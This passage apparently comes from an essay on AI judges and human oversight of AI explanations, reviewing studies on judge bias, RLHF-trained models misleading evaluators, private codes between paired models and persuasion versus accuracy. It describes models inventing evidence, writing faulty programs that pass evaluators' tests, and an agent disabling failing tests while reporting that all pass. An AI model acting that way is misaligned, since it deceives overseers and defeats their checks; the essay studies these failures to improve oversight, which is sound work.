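A judge's general preferences also seem to pass to the models it trains more easily than its knowledge does. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", rewarded by various graders. Training with graders that knew the right answers corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. But one strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model it trained then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had answered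 correctly before training. Replacing the judge with a majority vote of five didn't prevent the loss, and neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate showed it.

When a grader rewarded long answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. These were short factual answers, so the results may not carry over fully to explanations. But they suggest that an explainer would learn what kind of explanation a judge prefers more readily than whether the judge can spot a particular error.

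Other evidence supports premise 5. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judges to choose between answers to medical and scientific questions and to guide revisions. Both uses improved the answers. In training, a judge that gave ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models than the same judge giving true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though its ratings were less accurate in all four settings where the researchers checked them. The ratings separated answers that the verdicts treated as equal, which gave the model more to learn from. A judge can therefore be useful without being especially accurate. But the final grader was another language model, which may have shared the judge's preferences.

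Testing with a different evaluator can expose some failures. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied pairs of models trained together. In each pair, one model describes a third model's internal state in words, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the state from that description. On artificial data with known facts, all five pairs trained in the standard way developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor relied on to recover the state. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of the codes but could still use the true statements. As with tutors trained on simulated students, though, a different evaluator wouldn't expose a bias it shares with the first.

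Using people's approval as the reward doesn't solve the problem either. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human evaluations. Approval from human evaluators then rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. Evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. With the first reward, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

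The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, which made such faulty programs especially likely. The models were small and are now very old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training for approval raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but it also increased misleading language, including vague claims and true statements that create a false impression. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed 91,000 conversations and found that training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Most of the claims were still reasonably accurate, so persuasion doesn't require lying. But a developer who rewards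 explanations for convincing people can't assume they will also be accurate.

### Clear explanations and true ones

The post *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* argues that developers should train models to explain their work much more clearly. It lists three expected safety benefits. People could follow one AI system's reports about another, and they could stay usefully involved for longer before human oversight became the bottleneck. Misleading reports would also become better evidence of dishonesty, because fewer would result from clumsy writing. For example, if 90 of 100 misleading reports are clumsy and 10 are dishonest, eliminating 80 of the clumsy ones would raise the dishonest share from 10% to 50%.

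According to the post, models explain badly partly because the judges used in training often see everything an agent has done. A judge that already has the context doesn't penalise a report for leaving out something the reader needs. One commenter gave an example from software documentation, where a model replaced a note that only the first step of a process worked with a statement that all eight steps now ran. This made sense as a correction, but a reader who hadn't seen the old note would wonder why anyone had thought the steps might not run.

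The diagnosis that models assume readers share their context is plausible but untested, and the author has no direct evidence for it. The post also suggests other causes. Models practise writing for other models much more than for people, and they can't tell how closely a person has been following their work. A commenter quoted a user who found that a model's report after a nine-hour task made sense but took far too much effort to read. If the diagnosis is right, hiding the agent's history from the judge should help. The post proposes a public benchmark, perhaps with standards written by skilled human writers.

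A critic in the comments replied that rewarding clarity does not mean rewarding truth. When the truth is unwelcome, a model can write either the truth or a more welcome falsehood clearly, and a rubric for clear writing can't be used to tell them apart. For example, the agent at the bank could write "Three tests failed, so I disabled them" or "All 212 tests pass". Both sentences are clear, but the engineer would probably prefer to read the second.

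The critic adds that a clarity benchmark would reward whichever version people accept more easily. That would follow if the ratings reflected reader satisfaction, but a rubric limited to clarity would score the two versions the same. The post also treats truthfulness as a separate problem, so the objection applies mainly to anyone who uses a clarity score as evidence that a report is trustworthy. Still, a rubric that ignores truth is dangerous if another part of training rewards good news.

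Clarity still helps somewhat in catching falsehoods, because clear claims are easier to check. The engineer can find out in a minute whether all 212 tests pass, but "validation is in good shape" is too vague to check easily. A developer could therefore reward clear reports and separately penalise claims found to be false. This works less well for omissions, which leave no claim to check. The post also acknowledges that training models to be articulate might make them more persuasive.

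### Drafts, rewards and sign-off

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on how its scores are used. Using them to screen drafts carries the least risk. If the judge picks a poor explanation from the agent's 16 drafts, the engineer gets a worse one than they could have had, but they still read it, ask questions and make the decision. Even a weak judge can be worth using here if its scores correlate positively with how much people learn from similar explanations.

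However, choosing the explanation with the best overall score can backfire when the work is faulty. If the new payment software has a serious flaw, all 16 explanations support a bad change, and the highest-scoring one may simply be the most convincing. It is safer to have the judge screen for specific omissions, rejecting any explanation that doesn't mention the disabled tests, and then forward one with the best arguments for and against the change.

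When the same judge provides the reward in training, it affects every explanation the model will write later, and the model adapts to the judge's weaknesses. Developers therefore need a measure that the training doesn't optimise. They could regularly show people new explanations, including some that defend wrong answers, and stop training if the judge's scores rise while people's decisions get worse. They would need about 1,250 independent decisions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in correct decisions from 75% to 70%. At 20 minutes per decision, that is a little over 400 hours per version. An AI company could afford this at a few points during training, though not for every explanation. Correcting the judge's scores with a sample of human results might somewhat reduce the number of decisions needed.

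It is better to reward an explanation for what its recipient can do afterwards than for the impression it makes on a judge. Macina and colleagues consider learning gains the right goal for training tutors but not enough on their own, partly because rewarding only learning gains leaves out encouragement. In oversight, the equivalent would be to reward explanations for how well the overseer then makes decisions, including whether they reject bad work.

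Final sign-off is the riskiest use of a judge, because nobody would then check further whether the engineer had understood the explanation. Suppose engineers misunderstand 50 of every 1,000 explanations, and a judge approves 95% of those they understand and 40% of those they misunderstand. About 2.2% of the approved explanations are then misunderstood, compared with 5% without a judge. If training the explainer against this judge raises the approval rate for misunderstood explanations from 40% to 90%, that share rises to 4.7%, so the judge provides almost no protection. Its overall approval rate rises only from 92% to 95%, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement in the explanations.

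A model could be more useful at this stage by helping test the engineer. It could generate a question, such as what happens to a payment if the connection drops halfway through, and mark the answer against the code. This is easier than predicting from the explanation whether the engineer has understood. Judges in *MisconceptDialogue* agreed well with people about whether an answer showed understanding. Using a model this way would also reduce the effort of testing, which weakens premise 2.

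Such a test has its own weaknesses. The explainer might learn to prepare engineers only for the likely questions, and a model that missed the flaw in the software wouldn't produce a question about it. Some test cases should therefore be past changes with known flaws, presented with the kind of confident explanation an AI system would write for them. Engineers who approved one of these would learn immediately that they had been wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed this kind of feedback before they stopped trusting a bad adviser.
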